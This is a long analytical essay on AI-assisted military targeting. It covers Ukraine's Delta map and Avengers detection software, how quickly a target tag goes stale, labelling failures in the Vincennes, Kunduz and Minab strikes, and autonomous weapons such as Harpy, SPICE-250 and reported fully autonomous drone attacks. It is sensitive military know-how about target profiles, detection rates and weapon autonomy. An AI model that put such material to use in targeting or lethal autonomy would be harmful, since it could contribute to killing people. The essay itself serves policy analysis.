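The figure most often quoted for Avengers is 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment detected per week, an average of one every 50 seconds. Ukrinform's *Thanks to AI, Ukrainian military detect 12,000 targets every week* attributes it to the ministry, which announced it in September 2024. The Cipher Brief still cites "up to 12,000 enemy assets per week". Around the same time as the announcement, according to CSIS, military personnel were contributing information on more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, about eleven times the Avengers rate. Neither number shows how many different vehicles were involved, because three drones filming one howitzer might produce three detections.

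Newer figures from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence measure performance instead of volume. The ministry's *Smart weapons* reports that the software detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in Vezha's video, taking 2.2 seconds per piece. Like the published figures for Maven, this rate leaves out false alarms. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) describes the same 70% as accuracy "for unique units", which could mean something different.

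Avengers also seems to examine only a small part of the video. Its models analyse more than 100,000 streams a month, according to *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* (Euromaidan Press), while the ministry counts more than 75,000 streams a day in Delta. If both count streams in the same way, the software examines fewer than one in twenty. An empty area on the map may therefore mean only that neither software nor a person has examined the footage.

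People still validate the targets, decide which scarce munitions to use on them and manage the risk of escalation. The Cipher Brief suggests treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a sign that people are rubber-stamping targets. The weekly total of 12,000 detections is weak evidence of overload on its own, because if 500 people shared them, each would review only three or four a day. But detections come in bursts, and during an armoured assault one crew might receive dozens in an hour, when it has the least time to examine them.

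### When several reports describe one vehicle

Suppose one drone crew reports a howitzer at the edge of a wood, and ten minutes later another crew reports a howitzer 80 metres away. Someone has to decide whether there are two howitzers or one that moved.

People appear to make most of these decisions in Delta. Crews attach new observations to an existing object, and intelligence cells combine reports, correct mistakes and distribute the result. An electronic-warfare team might recognise a radio emitter that a video analyst had missed, and everyone who opens the record can then see both pieces of evidence. Andreasen describes no automatic rule for merging entries, and The Cipher Brief proposes automated removal of duplicates, among other changes.

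If an analyst wrongly merges two vehicles, one disappears from the map and its history is added to the other's. For example, a truck seen unloading shells and a similar truck carrying bread could become a single entry, with the evidence from the first and the position of the second. An analyst can also fail to merge two reports of the same howitzer, which then appears on the map twice, and two units may use ammunition on it.

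Duplicates can also create false confidence. Two operators who watch the same blurred stream may each log a tank, and a third person may take this as independent confirmation. If each operator is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If the same misleading picture fools them both, that figure could stay close to 10%. Comparing the source and time of each report can reveal the duplication, so those fields matter even when the position is perfect.

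### From the map to a strike

A module called Target Hub turns an entry into a task. In *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says units can add targets from the map, rank them, assign them and see which ones another unit is already handling. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers "Uber" for strikes* describes how the first corps to test the module uses it. A scout enters a sighting, Delta lists the friendly units able to hit it, and a commander orders one to strike. The corps said written requests had sometimes taken up to three days, while the new process takes minutes.

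Three days was presumably the worst case, and the corps was promoting its own project. But Andreasen describes similar delays in the US Army, where a drone crew may read out coordinates by radio and send a screenshot to a staff section, which enters the target into one program and then types it again into the artillery system. Sharing one record removes the retyping and the chance of mistyping a digit. It also lets one crew keep watching the vehicle while an analyst checks its type and a strike crew works out whether it is within range.

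After an attack, troops upload the video to Delta, and specialists from Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, verify the result. Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, reports a total of 257,264 drone hits in October. Units earn rewards for confirmed hits, which gives them good reason to record hits but also some reason to exaggerate, so the outside check is valuable. The check comes too late to protect anyone from a mistaken tag, but it could help analysts identify which sources make mistakes.

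The entry also makes the weapon's task easier. In the earlier invented example, about 15% of the classifier's flags were correct when it searched 1,000 objects. If a recent entry narrows the search to five vehicles, one of them the target, the share rises to 82% with the same classifier. A photograph in the entry could raise the share further by showing a feature that distinguishes the target truck from the other four vehicles.

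Military exercises suggest that the combined advantage is large. According to CEPA, ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta to the Hedgehog exercise in Estonia, where the drone forces eliminated two battalions in a day. The Ukrainians also brought years of combat experience, so it is unclear from this result how much of their success came from the shared map.

### Links, formats and positions

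Delta stores its data on servers abroad, where Russian missiles can't reach them, but users then need an internet connection. At the front, they have relied heavily on Starlink satellite terminals. Lyuba Shipovich, head of the Ukrainian technology group Dignitas, told CEPA that Delta can also work offline. An offline copy is useful for trenches and minefields but much less so for vehicles, because it keeps displaying them where they were when the connection failed.

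Different armies' computers also need agreed formats for positions, times and types. A NATO spokesperson told Janes that Delta follows the alliance's standards. In 2023 it proved compatible with 15 systems from 10 countries and able to exchange data over Link 16, the NATO protocol that F-16 fighters use. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) reports that the Ukrainian team tested five standards that year, up from one in its first three years of exercises. Small mismatches can change what a tag means. If one army's software distinguishes "probable enemy" from "enemy" and another's has only "enemy", the second army will not see that the observer was unsure.

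Tollast and colleagues point out that allies whose systems aren't connected could use scarce weapons on the same target twice, or one ally could approve a target that another had marked as too risky for nearby civilians. Allies therefore need to share protective tags as reliably as target tags.

A target's position is harder to fix accurately than it looks on a map. If a drone observes a truck from a kilometre away and its compass is off by two degrees, the marker will be about 35 metres to one side. In a depot with trucks parked every 10 metres, the marker could be on the wrong truck even though the observer identified the right one. Andreasen warns that an old coordinate, a weak identification or a poor handover can send a drone that works perfectly to the wrong place.

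Unlike a mistake in a private notebook, which affects one crew, a mistake on the shared map can mislead every unit that relies on it. A correction also reaches everyone, but someone has to notice the error first, and people who see the same symbol on every screen may have less reason to doubt it.

A map can also mislead when every entry is correct. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds "eyes" of Ukraine's partners with phantom advances* quotes an example from Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president. Delta showed where Russian forces had entered an area, but not whether they were small raiding groups or what losses they had suffered. Western partners could therefore conclude that Russia held ground where fighting continued. Zelenskyy had a political interest in disputing Russian gains, but the problem is real, because a symbol showing that troops are present is easy to read as showing that they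 control the area.

### How quickly a tag goes stale

A tag on a moving object starts to age as soon as the observer looks away. If a truck moves at speed v and nobody sees it for time t, it could be anywhere in a circle of radius vt. The number of similar trucks that a weapon might confuse with it depends on the area of that circle:

expected number of similar trucks in reach = density × π(vt)².

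At 10 metres a second, or 36 km/h, a truck can travel 300 metres in 30 seconds. A circle with that radius covers 0.28 square kilometres. If there are 20 similar trucks per square kilometre, the circle contains about 5.7 of them on average.

| Time unseen | Radius | Similar trucks in reach | Chance that a blind pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 m | 0.16 | 93% |
| 10 seconds | 100 m | 0.63 | 74% |
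| 30 seconds | 300 m | 5.7 | 18% |
| 1 minute | 600 m | 23 | 4% |
| 5 minutes | 3 km | 565 | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that the trucks are scattered at random and that the weapon picks one without being able to tell them apart. If N is the number in the third column, the chance of picking the right truck is (1 − e^(−N))/N. N grows with the square of the time, so doubling the wait quadruples the number of similar trucks in reach.

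A new sighting resets the tag's age to zero. If an observer finds the truck again after 25 seconds and the weapon arrives five seconds later, the number in reach falls from 5.7 to 0.16. But the observer must find the right truck, and after 25 seconds there are about four others it could be. If the observer picks the wrong one, the mistaken tag gets a new timestamp, which makes it look more trustworthy than the old tag.

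Frequent sightings reduce this risk. Splitting the same period into n equal gaps divides each circle's area by n², so the total across all gaps is N/n. Looking every five seconds for half a minute reduces the total from 5.7 to 0.94, and looking every second reduces it to 0.19. A drone that keeps its camera on the truck is therefore much more useful than one that leaves and comes back.

The formula is a rough guide, because real trucks keep to roads, stop and park. On a single road, the number in reach grows in proportion to the time, not its square. An inaccurate position widens the circle from the start, so an error of 35 metres raises the number in reach after five seconds from 0.16 to 0.45.

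Turned around, the formula gives an expiry time for a tag. If N is now the largest number of similar objects that a commander will accept, then

expiry time = √(N / (π × density)) / v.

With a limit of half a truck, the tag in this example expires after about nine seconds. A tag on a rocket launcher moving at the same speed, with one similar launcher per ten square kilometres, lasts about two minutes. A bunker's position doesn't expire, but its label can if the occupants leave. A sensible system would use different expiry times for different types of object.

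According to CSIS, Delta never deletes data, which allows analysts to follow developments over months and could help investigators reconstruct why a unit attacked. Users can filter entries by time and status, but they must judge for themselves when an entry is too old to use. They can receive alerts about changes in a chosen zone or type of object. *See more, plan more precisely*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes another alert that announces new imagery of a chosen area. Neither kind of alert would tell users that a truck had driven away unobserved.

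### Attacking from the map without looking again

Britain is building a comparable network, the Digital Targeting Web, to connect satellites, drones, electronic-warfare systems and soldiers with weapons. It is at an earlier stage than Delta, and its planners intend more automation from the start. Tollast and colleagues quote a presentation from the programme that lists "automation by default, human by exception" among its principles. The network would automatically match sensors and weapons to targets. Britain is also considering using battlefield data from Ukraine to identify targets, according to *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Germany plans to adapt Delta itself for its own forces, though without access to Ukraine's combat data.

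Tollast and colleagues write that such a network could eventually allow a drone to investigate an object detected by a satellite and instantly send the object's coordinates to an artillery unit, with no person involved. They do not present this as existing practice.

No fielded weapon is publicly known to attack a target from a shared picture like Delta's without a person's decision. The Ukrainian ministry states that a human operator makes the final decision on the target and the attack. Andreasen writes that many experienced pilots still fly the last stretch by hand because they hit more often that way than with the available tracking software. A pilot who finds an empty field, or a tractor where the map showed a howitzer, can call off the strike.

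However, a person can decide to attack without looking again. Delta passes data to TOPAZ, the Polish fire-control system that Ukraine uses for howitzers and mortars. An ordinary shell has no camera, so unless a drone or an observer watches the target while the gun fires, the attack relies on the recorded sighting, however old it is. That may be good enough for a bunker, but a truck could be 300 metres away after half a minute.

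Ukraine does have a weapon that can attack without individual approval, the Octopus interceptor, which The Cipher Brief describes as designed to detect and destroy incoming drones. Because it detects targets itself, it doesn't need a tag from the map. Ukrainian planners want to combine the two approaches, and CSIS describes their long-term aim as a live picture that every autonomous system can access. The test in which one drone found a parked car using another drone's photographs suggests that much of the technology already exists. A weapon built this way could read a map entry, fly to the area and search for the object shown in the stored picture. The last person to look at the target might then be the one who tagged it, perhaps without knowing that anyone would attack it.

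## Vincennes and Kunduz: strikes in which the label did not fit the object

A weapon can work perfectly and still destroy the wrong thing if its target has been mislabelled. Military investigators reconstructed two such strikes in detail. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that its crew had labelled a fighter. In 2015 an American gunship in Kunduz, Afghanistan, attacked a hospital instead of a nearby Taliban compound. These cases help explain how labels go wrong before they reach a weapon, which matters for autonomous weapons because one that picked its own targets from a map or a list would depend on the same labels. The cases are a poor guide to how well a machine would choose targets, since people chose them both times.

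### An airliner labelled as a fighter

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the ship's computer recordings with what the crew remembered. Distances below are in nautical miles.

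| Time (GMT) | The ship's recorded data | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles and 900 feet, track number 4474 | Label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | Track number changes to 4131 | Challenge an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Report a military transponder code and tag the track "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | One officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
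| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | The captain holds fire at 20 miles; some remember a descent |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The captain turns the firing key and the missiles launch |

The F-14 label probably came from a real signal that the crew matched to the wrong aircraft. A transponder answers radio queries with a code, and US intelligence associated one military code with Iranian F-14s. The ship's identification supervisor had selected the airliner's symbol as it left the runway. The symbol then moved with the aircraft, but the area from which the equipment read replies stayed around the airport until an operator moved it by hand. As a result, for almost 90 seconds, a reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could appear on the display as the airliner's. Atmospheric conditions that day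 could carry such a signal to the ship. Fogarty never identified the aircraft that sent it, but the ship's main computers, which matched each reply to a radar track, recorded no military code from Flight 655.

The crew had also started from a hostile assumption, because a standing instruction told ships to mark every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". With that assumption in place, one stray code was enough for an apparent identification. An operator attached "F-14" to the symbol on the large screens in front of the captain, where everyone could see the label but not the aircraft's altitude, which the screens could not show. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the region, had the standing instruction corrected afterwards.

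Several people could have caught the mistake. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had a console that showed the aircraft climbing, but he relied on his subordinates' reports. The ship's computers were sending the correct, rising altitudes to other ships over a data link. On the frigate USS Sides, two operators thought the aircraft was a pilgrimage flight and recalled reporting this to a superior, who did not remember hearing it.

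The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, did not consider the aircraft a threat either. It had not behaved like a combat aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1* adds that Carlson judged it to be an airliner but did not report this because he assumed the cruiser's more advanced radar gave a better picture. Carlson's testimony to Fogarty was less definite. He gave an F-14's limited ability to attack ships as one reason for dismissing the threat, so he may still have accepted the F-14 label at the time.

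### One track number, two aircraft

The airliner was reported to be descending, although it never stopped climbing. Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, later offered an explanation for the report. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, examined his explanation in detail.

Each ship numbered new tracks from its own block of numbers. The Vincennes labelled the airliner 4474, and the Sides, which had detected it at almost the same moment, labelled it 4131. The Vincennes's computers matched both numbers to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 without alerting the operators. Another ship then gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Rogers recalled that when the airliner was 20 miles away, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number instead of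 selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and read out the data for the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

Fogarty's log confirms part of this account. It shows that the number changed at 06:48 and that 4474 reappeared at 06:51 as a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. It also shows that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when the number belonged to a jet 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the target flying at 445 and 450 knots, close to the jet's speed and well above the airliner's 380.

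The evidence that this mix-up produced the reports of a descent is weaker. The ship did not record its internal conversations, so the captain's question is known only from memory. The tactical information coordinator, who made most of the reports of a descent, remembered the number changing to 4131 and used the new number when reporting the F-14. The timing also weakens the case. The computers dropped 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked, no later than about 06:53:45, which is roughly when the coordinator's reports stopped being accurate. If the log's times are right (some are estimates), the A-6's data could have started the belief that the target was diving, but the final reports could hardly have come from it.

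Fogarty concluded that no track crossover had occurred, on the grounds that two aircraft never shared the number 4131. But Rogers's explanation concerns two aircraft that used 4474 one after the other, so Fogarty's conclusion does not rule it out.

Fogarty favored stress as the explanation. The coordinator was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and may have unconsciously made the data fit. The investigation also suggested that the coordinator might have called out distances that others heard as altitudes. An aircraft closing from 11 miles to 9 would then have seemed to drop from 11,000 feet to 9,000.

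Roberts (1992) reports in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that a navy medical team that visited the ship found it "highly implausible" that five or more people had misread their displays in the same way. The finding comes from a draft quoted in Rogers's own book. It also matters less if those people influenced one another, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had reached their conclusions independently. Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis, thinks the question may never be settled. A later paper from the same school, *The Vicennes incident*, treats the mix-up as one possible explanation, while the Naval History and Heritage Command presents it as fact.

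It is well established that the number was changed and reused, and a brief look at the wrong aircraft's data is on record, but it is unproven that this look affected the decision to fire. The mix-up cannot explain the F-14 label, because the crew had applied it a minute before 4474 came back into use.

Senior officers also disagreed about how much the reported descent mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the issue, since Rogers had less than five minutes to decide about an unidentified aircraft that was approaching the ship and not answering warnings. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

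Whatever effect the flaw had that day, it would be easy to fix. The computers also gave each track an internal number, which the crew could not see and which stayed the same from detection to impact. This kept the two aircraft distinct in the system, but people looked them up by a number that was not permanent. Showing operators a permanent number, or keeping a released number out of use for a few hours, would prevent the confusion.

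### A hospital 400 metres from the target

An entry on a no-strike list, like any protective tag, works only if the people aiming the weapon have it and can match it to the building they see. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) had given US officials the coordinates of its trauma centre in Kunduz. The military had entered them correctly on its no-strike list, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

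In the early hours of 3 October 2015, Afghan forces wanted an AC-130 gunship to attack a Taliban-held building. The Washington Times (2016), citing the investigation, reported that the crew took off 69 minutes early and had no time to load the no-strike list. A ground commander emailed it to the aircraft, but the crew never received it because the satellite system for text and images had failed. He did not check whether it had arrived. If he had, the crew could have received the hospital's location by voice. The same failure cut the aircraft off from updates by several headquarters, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016).

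Near Kunduz, the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and withdrew to an orbit eight miles from the target. The distance made their targeting equipment less accurate, as Spokane Public Radio's *Attack on MSF Hospital a Tragic but Avoidable Accident, Pentagon Finds* (2015) explains. When they entered the coordinates of the Taliban building, the system directed them to an open field. At eight miles, an aiming error of less than two degrees shifts the view by 400 metres.

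The crew then searched for a building that fitted a verbal description from the Afghan forces and settled on the hospital, which roughly matched, according to the summary quoted by Red River Radio (2016). The operator of the aircraft's television sensor warned that this might be the wrong building, entered the coordinates again and found the real target. But after an exchange with the ground force commander and the controller directing the aircraft, the crew turned the weapons back to the hospital. The label "Taliban-controlled" was correct for the building the Afghans had described, but the crew applied it to the hospital because the description was loose enough to fit both.

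Firing began at about 2:08 a.m. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) started alerting US officials at about 2:19, but its messages had to pass through several levels of command, and the attack continued until about 2:38. MSF counts 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. The investigation found that nobody in the aircraft or the ground force knew the building was a hospital. The US commander in Afghanistan nevertheless concluded that some of them had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict.

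The no-strike list alone might not have been enough. The crew needed a building's position to check it against the list, and the error that had placed the target in a field could also have shifted the hospital's apparent position away from its entry. A warning that a hospital stood within 500 metres of the target would have been more robust, because it would have given the crew a reason to find the hospital before firing. They could not easily have recognised it by sight, since it had no protective symbol readily visible at night.

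*Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (Hickman, 2016) recommends backup communications and a written procedure for using the no-strike list. It also recommends removing unnecessary parallel computer systems so that all headquarters work from one accurate picture.

### A school still recorded as a military site

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Other reports give different totals.

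There is less evidence about the Iran school strike than about Kunduz or the Vincennes because the Pentagon has not published its findings. Its inquiry began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that in July members of Congress demanded the results. Most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

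Those officials said that the United States had identified the site as a military facility many years earlier. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. These details come from US media reports relayed by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026). The label was at least seven years out of date when the missiles struck, and a correction had existed for at least six. The Wall Street Journal (2026) had also reported in June that investigators had found a note from an analyst that nobody had acted on.

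In CNN's version, as Σγούρδου (2026) relayed it for HuffPost Greece, military personnel ignored warnings about old information in the database, which is a different failure from a note never reaching them. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, it is unclear whether the people who approved the strike had received the correction.

Erfan's headline blames AI, which goes beyond the evidence. The investigators reportedly listed overreliance on AI as one contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. According to the officials, some people at CENTCOM expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. None of these reports shows that software created the false label or chose the school. If the officials are right,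 staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound, without knowing whether the software could have given one.

### Which checks would have caught the errors

The three strikes involved four kinds of label failure. Two occurred at Kunduz, where the crew put the enemy label on the wrong building and never received the protective label.

| Failure | Example | Perception on board the weapon | Shared picture | Second human look |
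|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Airliner tagged "F-14" | Probably, with a camera in daylight | Only if it also carried the doubts | Yes, from the original data |
| Right label on the wrong object | Hospital taken for a Taliban building | Only with a picture of the right building | Yes, if it showed where the crew was aiming | One crew member did notice |
| Label out of date | School recorded as a military site | Only if it looked for signs of civilian use | Yes, if it included the 2019 note | Yes, with a recent image |
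| Label not delivered | Hospital's no-strike entry | Unlikely at night without a visible symbol | Yes, with a working link or a copy loaded before take-off | Yes, if someone had called the crew |

Better perception would have helped most in the Vincennes case. An airliner and a fighter look very different to a camera, but the ship's radar operators could not tell how large the aircraft was. In Kunduz, a classifier trained to recognise buildings would have found one at both sites, without showing which of the two the Afghans meant. A weapon sent to Minab with an old photograph might have detected the painted walls, or it might have matched the outline of the roof to the photograph and continued its attack.

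The Vincennes already shared a picture with other ships over a link. The link carried the correct altitude, but it also caused the change of track number, and the cruiser's crew passed the F-14 label to other American forces by radio. The link did not carry the opinion of the officer who had called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), or the judgment aboard the Sides. If the tag had read "F-14, disputed", everyone who saw the track would have known that someone disagreed. A shared map could likewise mark a building's label as disputed when an analyst reports that its use has changed.

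A second human look was the most widely useful check, but noticing the error was not enough. The sensor operator in Kunduz found the right building, and the attack on the hospital still went ahead. The adviser on the Vincennes was in effect a second reviewer, but he repeated the first report without checking it against the console. A second reviewer, like someone approving a target that Maven proposes, needs independent evidence and a rule that an unresolved doubt stops the attack. Such a rule is risky when the aircraft really is a fighter and the ship has a minute left. The risk would have been much lower in Kunduz, where the crew had time to compare the two buildings, or in Minab, where the target was a building and could not move.

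### If the weapon had chosen the target

The Vincennes's computers had the aircraft's correct altitude, while the crew had the wrong one. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. But whether a machine would have done better also depends on its target profile. In defending the captain, Crowe emphasised that the aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying directly toward the ship, gave off no radar emissions that would identify it and did not answer warnings. All of this was true of the airliner, though Crowe's list left out that the airfield also had civilian use. A weapon with flawless sensors and a profile built from those facts could have fired too.

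In Kunduz, a vague description would not have misled a machine, but the machine would have faced the same open field. Its designers would have had to decide in advance whether it should break off or search nearby for a likely building. The hospital would have been spared if the machine broke off. If it searched, it would have had the crew's problem of choosing a building, without a sensor operator to object. In Minab, the missiles flew to the location in the target record, as an autonomous weapon working through a list of fixed targets would have done.

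These cases cannot show whether machines make such mistakes more or less often than people. Investigators and journalists examined them because they ended in disaster, and there is no count of the strikes in which the label was right or someone corrected it in time. The cases also don't include errors that only a machine might make, such as mistaking a shadow for a vehicle.

The Kunduz attack lasted half an hour, so a message could still stop it after it began, although too late for many of the victims. A missile or one-way drone given the same wrong label for its target strikes only once, so any correction has to arrive before it hits.

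## Harpy, SPICE-250 and a Ukrainian test: weapons that find their own targets

Some weapons search an area for targets that nobody has tagged individually. People still choose the kind of target, write the target profile and decide how close a match must be, but the weapon finds the individual object and attacks it. Such weapons are older than modern AI. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to shoot down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it, according to Sari. It detects, tracks and fires at threats without operator input during the engagement. Until now, armed forces have used these systems mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. A crude profile is good enough there because almost no harmless object approaches a warship at the speed of a missile.

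### Harpy: matching a radar signal

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. It attacks air-defence radars on the ground. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari explains that a crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. Harpy searches for radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of signals from hostile air-defence systems. It dives on the source when it confirms a match, but aborts the attack if the radar stops emitting.

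Before launch, people judge that active enemy radars are military objectives, compile the library and set the confidence level required for a match. The weapon then gathers the information, assesses the match and selects one emitter.

A signal makes an easier target profile than a picture, partly because darkness and paint don't change it. A radar has to transmit to work, and its transmissions have measurable properties, such as their frequency and the length and spacing of their pulses. These properties depend on what the radar is for, so a radar that guides missiles transmits differently from one that tracks rain clouds.

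A receiver also has far fewer harmless things to confuse with the target than a camera does. In the earlier example of a camera passing over 1,000 objects, only about 15% of the classifier's flags were correct. Suppose instead that the area has 20 radars, 5 of them hostile air-defence sets and the rest on ships, at airports and at weather stations. With the same error rates, 86% of the flags would be correct. If clearer signals also cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the share would rise to 97%, a much smaller gain than the one from having fewer harmless objects.

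The signal also shows that the radar is working at that moment, whereas a tank looks the same an hour after its crew has abandoned it. Harpy aborts when the signal stops, so the match in effect expires very quickly. The radar's crew may survive by switching it off, but the attacker still gains something because a silent radar cannot guide missiles.

Harpy also avoids the kind of mismatch that probably produced the F-14 label aboard the Vincennes. It steers toward the source of the signal, so it has no separate step in which it could assign the signal to the wrong object.

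But a signal library identifies a radar's type, not its owner, and two armies at war may use the same model. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both inherited Soviet air-defence systems. A radar also emits the same pulses beside a block of flats as in a desert, so whoever chooses the search area has to consider nearby civilians before launch.

### SPICE-250: matching a picture

SPICE-250, a glide bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, can select targets by their appearance. According to Sari, in automatic recognition mode it learns the characteristics of certain target types before a strike, then compares them with its camera view. The user sets a policy on whether it may attack a secondary target.

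Sari thinks the machine does a larger share of the work here than with Harpy, partly because the bomb classifies objects by "proxy features". These are things a sensor can measure that stand in for what matters legally, such as a gun barrel and a turret for a tank. The bomb must also track the object between detecting it and striking it.

Looks are a weak proxy because much of what makes an object a lawful target is invisible. A picture can't show whether a lorry belongs to the army or a farmer, or whether the people inside a vehicle have given up fighting. If a is the share of matches that really are of the intended type, and b is the share of objects of that type that forces may lawfully attack in that place at that time, then

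share of matches that are lawful targets = a × b,

as long as none of the mistaken matches happens to be a lawful target too. The figures below are invented.

| Profile | a: right type | b: lawful if right type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar that is transmitting | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Tank | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Lorry of a model the army uses | 95% | 60% | 57% |

A perfect classifier would raise the figure for lorries only to 60%. To raise it further, people have to increase b, for instance by sending the weapon only to a supply road in an evacuated district, where nearly every lorry is military. The reliability of a weapon that finds its own targets therefore depends heavily on decisions people make before launch.

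Learned profiles are also harder to inspect. An engineer can compare an entry in a signal library with a recording of the radar, but a trained network's profile of a tank is stored as a very large set of numbers, so testers learn what the network responds to mainly by running it on pictures. A network may score well while responding partly to the churned mud around tanks, and its errors appear only when the ground is dry.

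### The test near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 several outlets reported that fully autonomous Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers. The reports go back to a single article, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) identifies as a *New Scientist* story of 10 June. The *New Scientist* story's source for the test was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company.

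Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises the claim that ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. Gerald Mako's article in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), dates the test to around mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. In what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without further human input. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company has not repeated the trial.

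The drones were to attack anything they detected. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist*. Their target profile was therefore whatever the detector had learned to recognise. The main human judgment was the choice of area. If only enemy soldiers were fighting there, the order to attack everything there resembled an artillery barrage on a trench. But it made no exception for a medic, a wounded man or a soldier with raised hands.

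The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. *Line Crossed?* says the manufacturer "confirmed" the deaths, but the claim came from him, so this is not independent confirmation. He also has an interest in the subject, since he is developing a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its rules. The quadcopters sent back no video, so the count of two dead must come from another source, such as another drone watching from above.

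The claim is plausible, since a detector connected to a target lock would have been enough, and both existed in 2024. It is much weaker as evidence of performance, because nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing what the ten drones passed over and what each one hit.

Ukrainian policy at the time of the reports did not allow such attacks, but accounts of the rule differ. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits using AI "during the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, that would ban the target lock, which is common on Ukrainian drones. *Line Crossed?* describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, which fits Ukrainian practice better, because with a lock the pilot has already chosen the target. Neither article dates the rule, so it is unclear whether the 2024 test broke it. CSIS found that Ukrainian systems "typically" do not find, select and engage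 targets entirely on their own, which does not rule out a one-off trial.

### Zaporizhzhia and Crimea

Investigators have more physical evidence about a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Molniya drone exploded near a filling station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular filling station. They think the drone then chose its own final target on the approach, from types of object it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks.

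The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six transmitted no radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them. It doesn't prove that software chose the target, because a drone could also reach fixed coordinates by comparing the ground with stored pictures. Better evidence that software chose the target comes from the onboard computer, an Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, and the experts said its code showed which kinds of object the drone was to recognise and attack.

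Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. The *New York Times* reporters photographed the modules in the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS nevertheless called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

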